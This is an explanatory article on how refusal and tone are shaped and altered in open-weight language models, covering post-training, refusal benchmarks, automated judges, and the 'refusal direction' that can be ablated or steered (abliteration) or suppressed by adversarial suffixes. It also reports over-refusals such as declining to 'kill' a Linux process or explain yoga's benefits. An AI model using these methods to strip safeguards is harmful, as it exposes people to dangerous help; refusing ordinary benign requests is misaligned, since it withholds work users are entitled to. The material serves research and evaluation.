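# How refusal behaviour and tone are modified in open-weight large language models

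## What refusal and tone are, and where they come from

An open-weight language model is a large language model whose trained parameters, or weights, other people can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are families of such models. Their developers usually release a chat version trained to answer questions, decline certain requests and write in a recognisable manner. A refusal is a reply that declines a request, for any reason. Tone is the manner of a reply (warm, curt, formal), as opposed to its content. Anyone who has the weights can change both. A hospital may want a model that discusses drug doses readily, a shop may want a friendlier assistant, and someone else may want instructions that the developer meant the model to withhold.

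### One request, four replies

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train chat models, gives several replies to a user who asks where to buy steroids. The replies come from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and from copies of it that researchers had trained towards different personalities. The original model replied "I can't help with that." The copy trained to be caring wrote "I'd like to gently suggest exploring healthier approaches". Both replies are refusals, but the first is curt and the second is kind. A full answer would name a seller, while a partial answer might only explain what doctors prescribe steroids for and why the law restricts their sale.

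The curt refusal and the kind one are the same action in different tones. A partial answer and a full answer are different actions, and a model could give either one brusquely or gently. In practice, changing the tone can change some of the content too. The copy trained to be protective also declined, but it offered to discuss legal alternatives.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a coding scheme with three layers: what the reply does (full, partial or no compliance), what reason it gives, and how it is worded. The scheme codes the first layer by what the reply delivers, because a model may say it refuses and then answer anyway. The study applied the scheme to 3,200 replies from 16 models to harmful requests. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% claimed inability. An apology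 is a poor sign of whether a model has refused, because the share of refusals that include one varies widely. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4%. Among open-weight models, Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and the larger Qwen3-32B in 61%.

How a model refuses affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants neutral-looking requests, each with a benign or malicious motive to adopt, and showed them one of five types of reply, from flat refusal to full answer. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Participants liked full answers best even when playing someone with bad intentions, so developers can't treat user approval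 as a measure of safety. The partial answers were also deliberately vague and never admitted to holding anything back, and users may like such answers less if they learn this.

### Kinds of refusal

Models refuse requests for several reasons, including safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sort refusals into four groups. The table illustrates these with invented requests, except for the last.

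| Kind | Why the model declines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and policy | The answer could do harm, or the developer's rules exclude it | Help with planning a burglary |
| Lack of ability | The model has no means of doing the task | Telephoning a restaurant |
| Missing information | The request is too incomplete or ambiguous to answer | "When was it built?", with no building named |
| False refusal | No good reason exists | How to "kill" a Linux process |

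Joad and colleagues put requests for professional advice, such as a legal opinion, under the first heading, and questions that assume the model has a body or feelings under the second. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) uses a coarser division, between what a model should not do and what it cannot do, and puts missing information under "cannot".

The Linux example dates from around the release of Llama 2's chat models in 2023. A user wanted to "kill" a running program, the ordinary technical term for stopping it, and the model declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert, who reproduces the exchange, warns against blaming the training algorithm alone. The developer's choice of training examples, the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and any separate filter that screens messages also matter. He also reports that such refusals have become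 less prominent.

False refusals can arise on any of the other three grounds. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models answer questions from supplied documents and decline when the documents are inadequate. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it could have answered from the documents. It identified the correct reason for declining about 54% of the time. Later models may well do better. The distinction between declining when appropriate and identifying the right reason remains useful, because a developer who wants fewer safety refusals rarely wants to remove refusals that are due to missing information.

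### How post-training produces both

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base was given an unfinished sentence about the American president in 2006. It supplied the name, then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. This further training is called post-training, and it usually combines three methods.

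Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The developer collects requests paired with example answers, and training adjusts the weights to make each successive token of the answer more likely. Developers normally leave the request out of the training loss, so the model learns to produce answers, not requests. If the examples include polite refusals of harmful requests, the model learns refusal and politeness together.

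Preference training works on whole replies. People, or another model, compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* such that

P(reply 1 preferred to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then makes the chat model more likely to give high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting version. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train on the pairs themselves. In either case, the comparisons reflect judgements about both refusal and tone. Training favours gentleness if raters tend to choose the gentler of two refusals, and it favours refusing if they choose any refusal over any answer on some topic. Lambert lists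 over-apologising and false refusals among the symptoms of pushing this process too far.

The third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, scores answers that a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. It affects a model's manner less directly.

OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually explicit account of how such training sets the line between refusing and helping. It starts from a weakness in earlier practice, which taught models either to comply or to refuse depending on the apparent intent of the request. OpenAI's o3, trained that way, gave full technical detail on setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question sounded neutral, but refused to give the same facts when the question sounded more suspicious.

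Their replacement has two stages. For the supervised stage, they add the written safety policy to each request and record how a reasoning model thinks and replies with the policy in front of it. They then train on the original request without the policy, so that the model learns to apply rules it can no longer see. The examples teach three responses: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and points somewhere useful. In the reinforcement stage each reply earns

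reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both factors between 0 and 1. A fully harmful answer scores 0 for safety and so earns nothing, however useful it is. Suppose a bare "no" scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative scores 1 and 0.6 (the figures are invented). The second earns three times as much. The same reward thus decides what the model withholds and pushes it away from curtness.

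To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed, as far as possible, only in safety training. The model trained with the new method gave safer replies to dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other model on plainly malicious ones. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison because OpenAI used its own users' prompts and its own graders, and the models are not open-weight. The paper's description of the mechanism applies just as well to open models.

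### What holding the weights allows

Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge. A hosted service keeps those weights on the provider's machines, so customers can only send and receive text and adjust whatever settings the provider offers. The provider can also add safeguards outside the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, a filter blocked 2% of requests before any reply came back, and a user could easily mistake such a block for the model's own refusal.

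Someone who has downloaded the weights can omit the original system prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about attackers, but it holds for everyone with the weights. They can also read and alter the model's internal numbers while it runs, train the model further or edit the weights directly. There is no external filter unless they install one, and the developer cannot recall a copy. Research depends on the same access. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares how models represent two kinds of refusal internally, using a method that applies only to open-weight models. For closed models, researchers would have to infer the difference from the replies.

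If the developer has also released the pretrained base model, the holder can start from that instead. Lambert observes that false refusals can be hard to remove from finished chat models, and that it is often better to post-train the base model afresh. This takes far more data and computing than adjusting a finished model, so most methods in use start from the chat version.

### From text to activations

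A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before it can reply, software uses a chat template to turn the conversation into a single sequence of tokens. The template puts special marker tokens around each message to show whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or the assistant, and it ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates its reply one token at a time. Each model family has its own template, and using the wrong one gives the model a format it was not trained on, which can change its refusals even when the weights are unchanged.

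The last few template tokens, between the request and the reply, are of special interest because the model has by then processed the whole request but written nothing. Arditi and colleagues focus on these tokens, and Joad and colleagues treat the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state".

Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, commonly a few dozen. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream, and its value for a given token at a given layer is an activation. If xᵢ is the activation of token *i* on entering a layer, Arditi and colleagues write the update in two steps, here with the layer numbers left out:

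hᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

yᵢ = hᵢ + MLP(hᵢ)

Attention (Attn) brings in information from the current token and those before it. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. The next layer receives yᵢ. The formulas omit some rescaling steps that real models include. After the last layer, the model converts the activation of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

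Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Similarly, if a developer adds something to the stream midway through the stack, it affects every later layer.

### Vectors and projection

An activation is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and sums the results, so (2, 1) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. When one of the vectors has length 1, as (0.6, 0.8) does, the dot product measures how far the other extends in its direction. For an activation x and a direction v of length 1, three operations cover most of what later sections need:

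- the projection of x onto v, (x · v)v, is the part of x that lies along v;
- x − (x · v)v is what remains once that part is gone;
- x + αv moves x along v by an amount α.

With x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of x onto v is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it from x leaves (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this remainder with v is zero, so it has no component along v, and the part of x at right angles to v is unchanged. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of entries. This matters because researchers have found directions that track a model's behaviour, including the refusal direction, along which the activations for refused and answered requests differ.

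## Measuring refusal and tone before and after a change

A developer who has changed a model needs to know whether it now refuses the right requests and whether it still writes well. Developers usually send the same prompts to the original and modified models, label every reply, and compare how often each label appears. The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts, the form of the questions, and who or what labels the replies.

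### Three rates

Refusal tests use two sets of prompts: harmful requests that the model should refuse and benign ones that it should answer. The refusal rate is the share of the harmful requests that the model refuses. The false-refusal rate is the share of the benign requests that it refuses. Joad and colleagues also combine the two sets in one figure:

accuracy = (harmful requests refused + benign requests answered) / all requests

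The refusal rate on harmful prompts and the false refusal rate on benign prompts are only informative together, because a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing everything and on the second by answering everything. A developer who adjusts a model to cut its false refusals therefore needs to test it on both kinds of prompt.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 100 | 90 | 84 |
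| Benign requests refused, of 100 | 20 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |

After the change, the model refuses 84 harmful requests instead of 90 and answers 94 benign requests instead of 80, so accuracy rises from 170/200 to 178/200. The harmful set alone would suggest that the model had become less safe, and the benign set alone would show a clear improvement. Overall accuracy rises because it weights both kinds of error equally. The change removes 14 false refusals and adds 6 replies to harmful requests, so it is worth making only if such a reply is less than 14/6, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false refusal. The right ratio will differ between a homework helper and a security firm's internal tool.

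Accuracy also depends on how the evaluator assembles the test. Joad and colleagues built one set so that the original model scored exactly 50% on all three measures. This makes a change in either direction easy to see, but the starting score doesn't show how the model behaves outside that set.

The third rate is harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that receive harmful help. It is usually smaller than the share the model fails to refuse, because a reply that isn't a refusal can still dodge the question, get the facts wrong or break down into repetition. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested models he had edited to stop refusing. One classifier rated 75.1% of their non-refusals as harmful. At that rate, the 16 unrefused requests in the example would yield 12 harmful replies.

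Studies define refusal differently, and some definitions can make a broken model look safer. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a reply as "fulfilment" if it gives substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology, and counts everything else as refusal, including nonsense. Most of the models tested could not read requests written in Morse code or a cipher, so they produced gibberish and were scored as refusing almost all of these requests. A rise in the refusal rate under this definition may only mean that the model has stopped working.

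### What 100 prompts can show

The model in the example refused 90 of 100 harmful prompts, but another 100 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Its method produces ranges that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, which Young uses, behaves well even when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. For a share *p* of *n* prompts, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

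[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

This gives 83–94% for the original model and 76–90% for the modified one. The ranges overlap widely, so the drop of six could easily be due to chance. On the benign set, the ranges are 13–29% and 3–12% and do not overlap, which is good evidence that false refusals fell.

A set of 100 prompts is also too small to rule out rare failures. If a model refused all 100 harmful prompts, the interval would still include failure rates of up to almost 4%. Larger sets narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many prompts. One unmodified model in Young's study refused 89.9% of 972 harmful prompts, with an interval of 87.9–91.7%.

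A paired test gets more information from the same data than separate intervals do, because it uses the fact that both models answered the same prompts. McNemar's test considers only the prompts where the two models behaved differently, and gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if switches in either direction were equally likely. If six harmful prompts switched from refusal to answer and none switched back, that probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. If ten switched to an answer and four to a refusal, the totals are still 90 and 84, but the probability is about 18%. The developer therefore has to keep the result for each prompt as well as the totals. For the benign set, the probability is below 1% however the switches are distributed.

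The same modification method can also give different results from run to run, which none of the above covers. Young repeated ten of his edits with a different random seed, and the refusal rate on harmful prompts changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points. This variation matters little to someone judging one finished model, whose weights are fixed, but a great deal to someone claiming that a method reliably has a certain effect.

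### What the benchmarks test

A confidence interval only covers prompts like those in the test. The best-known public sets differ in what they ask and what they count.

*XSTest* (2023) tests for false refusals. Young's copy has 250 safe prompts, many of which superficially resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". The paper attributes such behaviour to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to alarming words regardless of what the sentence asks.

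*OR-Bench* (2024) addresses the same problem with an automated pipeline that can generate many test prompts. It counts a refusal as false whenever a safe and plausible answer was possible. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. The second is closer to a harmful request, and reasonable people might disagree about how to label some prompts like it.

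CoCoNot also tests refusals unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues drew five of their eleven prompt sets from it, covering refusals for safety, lack of ability and missing information. A developer who is reducing safety refusals can use such prompts to check that the model still asks for missing information instead of inventing it.

SORRY-Bench contains ten harmful requests in each of 44 topic categories. Xie and colleagues built it partly because earlier sets were lopsided, with almost three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. The categories range from crimes against children to unqualified legal advice, so the overall refusal rate is a poor measure of danger. GPT-4o, for example, mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics, as OpenAI's published rules permitted. An evaluator should read the results by category and decide which refusals the product needs.

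SORRY-Bench also rewrites each request in 20 ways, such as slang, technical language and other human languages. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the plain requests but more than 80% of those rewritten with a persuasive rationale, such as an appeal to authority. A modified model that matches the original on plain requests may still differ on reworded ones.

*HarmBench* (2024) is mainly for comparing methods of automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that defeat a model's refusals. Its first release tested 18 such methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), HarmBench's requests include standard harmful ones, harmful ones set in a realistic context, copyright violations and requests that involve images. Young used HarmBench's classifier to count harmful replies.

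*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) evaluates jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, by how useful the resulting replies are. StrongREJECT uses requests for specific harmful information and scores how much of it the reply supplies. Many jailbreaks worked far less well on this scoring, and in the judgement of human raters, than other evaluation methods had suggested, although papers often claim success rates near 100%. One reason is that jailbreaks that got past the safety training tended to make the model less capable. For any modification that reduces refusals, a lower refusal rate likewise doesn't show that the replies are useful.

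All of these sets are public. Young notes that developers may have tuned newer models on them, in which case a good score may partly reflect that tuning. Evaluators should write some private prompts if they can.

### Judges and how far to trust them

A serious test produces thousands of replies, so evaluators judge them automatically. Keyword matching, which searches for phrases such as "I cannot", needs the least computation. Classifiers such as WildGuard are language models trained to label refusals and harmful content. Evaluators can also give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging the replies.

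To compare judges, Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 replies by hand as fulfilment or refusal and used 4,400 of them as a test. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance from how often each party uses each label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because refusals made up 69.6% of the human labels. A judge that always answered "refusal" would agree with people about 70% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. If a judge uses each label as often as people do, a kappa of 0.37 corresponds to about 73% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.81 to about 92%.

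The table shows some of the results and approximately how long each judge took to go through a tested model's 440 replies once.

| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.37 | under 1 second |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 | 16 seconds |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 | 260 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.81 | 11 seconds |
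| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.84 | 112 seconds |

Young cites these figures as a reason to distrust keyword counts. However, the fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they were trained on labels that the same people had given to other replies to the same requests. WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier were built around their own definitions of refusal or harm. Part of the gap may therefore come from differing definitions, and a fine-tuned judge may do worse on unfamiliar material.

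A model used as a judge can also refuse the task. When Xie and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to reason step by step before giving its verdict, it often reacted to the harmful request and declined to give one. They counted these refusals as disagreements, and kappa fell to −0.51.

An evaluation's results depend on how the judge model is used as well as on which model it is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six evaluation methods on the same underlying model and found that how well they agreed with people differed widely. The two strongest methods broke the task into parts, while methods that asked for a single overall verdict did worse. Of the two, StrongREJECT first decides whether the reply is a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing it is, and JADES splits the harmful request into smaller criteria and scores each.

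Refusals are harder to measure in modified models, because the measurement methods have mostly been checked on replies from unmodified ones. In Young's study, keyword matching and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.73 on the original models and 0.40 on the main group of edited models. They disagreed about roughly 8% of the original models' replies and 28% of the edited models'. Many edited models answered the request and added a warning late in the reply. Keyword matching counted these replies as refusals, but WildGuard did not. When the keyword search covered only the first 100 tokens, the two methods gave the same refusal rate on average, but their rates for individual models still differed by a mean of 7 percentage points.

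WildGuard and a second language-model judge agreed much better, at 0.82. This doesn't show which method is right, because two judges can make the same mistake and no one labelled these replies by hand. Young recommends that people check a random sample of the replies on which judges disagree, plus a smaller sample on which they agree. Checking about 100 disagreements would estimate an error rate near 10% to within 6 percentage points. A developer with one modified model could read that many in an afternoon, which would probably be more useful than adding another automatic judge.

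### How far the model has moved

A change aimed at refusals may damage the rest of the model. One way to look for this is to compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token. If P is the original model's distribution and Q the modified model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they separate. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the modified model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

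Tools that remove refusals often compute this divergence for only the first token of the reply, which is quick because the model doesn't have to generate the rest. Young accepted only edits whose average first-token divergence on 100 harmless prompts was at most 0.1. He then tested the models on five benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction-following and programming. Across 56 modified models, first-token divergence had no visible relation to the change in benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.03). One experimental variant stayed within the limit but lost an average of 21 points on the benchmarks.

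A measure that covers the whole reply tracked capability loss better than one that covers only the first token. Young took the original model's replies to 350 benign prompts, had each model compute the probability of the same text, and averaged the difference in log probability per token. Larger differences tended to go with larger losses of capability (correlation −0.48). Helpful replies often open with a stock phrase, which may be why the first token predicts so little about the rest of the reply.

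Even the better measure can't replace tests of capability. A correlation of −0.48 leaves many exceptions, and divergence measures the size of a change, whether good or bad. For example, divergence will rise if a developer deliberately makes a model more formal.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

Some safety tests use multiple-choice questions because software can mark them easily. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) show in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that this format can hide refusals. They put each question from WMDP, a multiple-choice set on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B in two forms. One form listed four options and told the model to answer with a letter, and the other asked an open-ended question.

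Llama refused some questions in most of ten attempts when they were asked without answer options. When the prompt included the options and an instruction to reply with a letter, Llama almost never refused those questions, and it answered them correctly about as often as questions it had never refused. The instruction caused the drop in refusals, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. A WMDP score can therefore measure a model's knowledge without showing whether the model would refuse to share it with a user.

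The comparison is weakened by a difference in scoring. In the open form, Epifantsev and colleagues searched up to 256 tokens of text for refusal phrases. In the multiple-choice form, they checked only the most likely next token and counted a refusal if it was not one of the four letters, so a model that would have given a letter and then objected counted as having answered. A further experiment supports a real but modest effect. When they disabled the parts of Llama's attention layers that most favoured answer letters, the probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. The effect in Qwen was weaker.

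Test settings also affect the results. Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the chat template's marker tokens raised fulfilment of harmful requests by 7 to 30 points in Llama 2 and Gemma models, but not in Llama 3. Young cut replies off at 512 tokens, and about two thirds of his edited models' non-refusals reached that limit, so the judges scored incomplete replies. A fair comparison keeps the template, system prompt, length limit and method of choosing tokens the same for both models, and as close as possible to the intended product's settings.

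### Scoring tone

Tone has no equivalent of the refusal label, because warmth and formality are matters of degree. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, use an automatic measure called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, a small older language model, to calculate how likely a piece of text is after a lead-in that suggests closeness, such as "The friend said", and after one that suggests distance, such as "The stranger said". In simplified form,

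warmth = ln P(text | close lead-in) − ln P(text | distant lead-in).

A positive score means that the text is more typical of conversation between people who are close. The score takes little enough compute to track throughout training, and Ibrahim and colleagues used it to choose when to stop. But it measures how closely text resembles a kind of speech, as learned by a small model, and a reader may find the same text cloying or insincere. It also doesn't measure accuracy, which fell in the models they had trained to be warm.

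Human ratings directly measure how a reply's tone comes across to people. In a simple design, raters see two replies to the same prompt, one from each model in random order, and choose the warmer one. They should not know which model wrote which reply, and kappa can show whether they agree on what "warmer" means. The question has to be specific, because a general question about preference would partly measure whether the reply gave raters what they wanted. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants liked full answers best.

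With either method, a change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in tone. Suppose a model's refusals score 0 for warmth and its answers score 1. If it goes from refusing 50 prompts in 100 to refusing 25, its average warmth rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though it writes refusals and answers exactly as before. Comparing tone only on prompts that both versions refused or both answered avoids this mistake.

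## How refusal is represented inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine the activations it computes after reading a request and before starting its reply. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in those activations largely controlled whether a chat model refused. Later researchers have confirmed that moving activations along such a direction changes refusals, but they dispute that there is only one direction and that it represents refusal in general.

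### The difference in means

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the request and the reply. For a given layer and token, let μ be the mean activation over the harmful requests and ν the mean over the harmless ones. The difference in means is

r = μ − ν.

Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to a single request, such as its topic or wording, and keeps what separates the two groups. The length of r is the distance between the two means. Dividing r by its length gives the refusal direction r̂, a vector of length 1 that points the same way as r.

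Each combination of layer and template token yields one candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each kind. They chose the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. Because they chose it for its effects on these requests, they needed fresh prompts for the final tests.

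Two operations test whether the direction affects refusals or merely accompanies them. Activation addition moves an activation x towards the harmful mean:

x′ = x + r.

Directional ablation removes whatever component x has along the direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂.

Arditi and colleagues added r only at the layer it came from, but ablated r̂ at every layer. One addition is enough because it carries through to later layers, whereas a component removed at one layer can return if a later layer writes it back.

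### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries, with a harmful mean of μ = (5, 2) and a harmless mean of ν = (2, −2). Then r = μ − ν = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding r to the harmless mean gives (5, 2), the harmful mean.

Now take a harmful request with activation (4, 3). Its component along r̂ is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and ablation gives

(4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84).

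The mean component along r̂ is 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.4 for harmless requests and 4.6 for harmful ones. Ablation sets this component to 0 for every request, which leaves harmful requests 0.4 short of the harmless mean and shifts the harmless mean itself by 0.4. Both errors are small compared with the original gap of 5 between the means.

The error can be much larger, and it can't be detected from r, because subtracting 4.2 r̂ from both means moves them relative to zero without changing their difference.

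| | Harmless mean along r̂ | Harmful mean along r̂ | Every request after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original means | −0.4 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Shifted means, same r | −4.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the second case, ablation barely changes the harmful requests and carries the harmless ones almost to the harmful mean. It might cause refusals instead of preventing them. A corrected version puts the harmless average back after removing the component:

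x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ + (ν · r̂) r̂.

This takes (4, 3) to (0.88, −1.16), whose component along the direction is −0.4. The selection step partly protects plain ablation, because a candidate with its zero in the wrong place would probably fail to stop refusals. Even so, anyone who ablates a direction in a new model should check the model's responses to harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Adding and removing the direction

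Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They tested removing the refusal direction on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and adding it on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They counted refusals by keyword matching and also used Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label the replies to harmful requests as safe or unsafe.

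The unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful requests and usually answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction made them refuse fewer harmful requests and give unsafe replies. When the direction was added instead, they refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Anyone can also remove the direction by editing the weights, which is the basis of abliteration.

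Arditi and colleagues also ran an experiment that changed only the text of the prompt. They ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The adversarial suffix was a string of characters that a search program had found to stop the model refusing. They measured the cosine similarity between the final activation and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

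The activations' similarity to the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffix, but fell to roughly the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. Attention layers contain several heads, each of which can draw information from different tokens. The adversarial suffix shifted the attention of the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction from the harmful request to the suffix itself. This result covers only one suffix and one small model, but it is useful evidence because the direction tracked refusal without anyone editing the activations directly.

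### What steering proves

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, and directional ablation is a closely related method. Both change the activations instead of only observing them, so they can test whether a direction affects behaviour or only correlates with it. Pushing activations either way along the refusal direction changes what the model does.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their ablation results support necessity for the kinds of request they tested, and their addition results support sufficiency. Neither result rules out other directions with the same effect. Strong steering may also move activations to values they never take in ordinary use, so a response to steering does not prove that the model relies on that direction without it.

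Steering doesn't establish what the direction means, because the harmful requests in the data were mostly the same ones that the models refused. The vector μ − ν therefore mixes harmfulness with refusal, along with anything else that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning, and they describe the work as an existence proof.

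### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions that control refusal, using a method that did not depend on averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it repeatedly to reduce three errors: the model refusing too little when they added the vector to harmless requests, answering too little when they ablated it on harmful ones, and changing its replies to harmless requests under ablation.

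They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these effects. Such a region is a cone. Given basis vectors b₁ to bₙ, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cone contains every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ with all λ ≥ 0,

apart from zero itself. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), it covers every arrow between due right and straight up, including (0.6, 0.8). The weights cannot be negative, because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

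Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random, ablating them one at a time and scoring the replies. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect. This effect was weaker in larger Qwen models, possibly because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version, compared with 1,536 in the smallest).

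A cone of refusal directions doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, since the directions could all feed the same later process. Even perpendicular directions may not act independently. Removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but can change it in later layers, which combine their inputs non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction changed how strongly a perpendicular one appeared in later layers.

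They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, though the effect weakened as they found more. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together worked better than ablating one, which suggests that they capture different parts of refusal.

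The search was biased, however, because its example answers and refusals came from models steered with the difference-in-means direction. It was therefore looking for other directions that produce the same behaviour. An optimiser might also find directions that a model never uses by itself. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes did so, and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. This shows that input text can suppress that direction, at least when the text is optimised for the purpose.

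The difference in means may also represent something besides refusal, since ablating it lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Ablating the trained directions instead made that drop 40% smaller on average.

### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine what the directions that control refusal represent. They noticed that models refused less when the prompt stopped at the end of the request, without the template tokens that normally follow. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%. The request was the same in both cases, so they suspected that the decision to refuse is largely made over those last few tokens.

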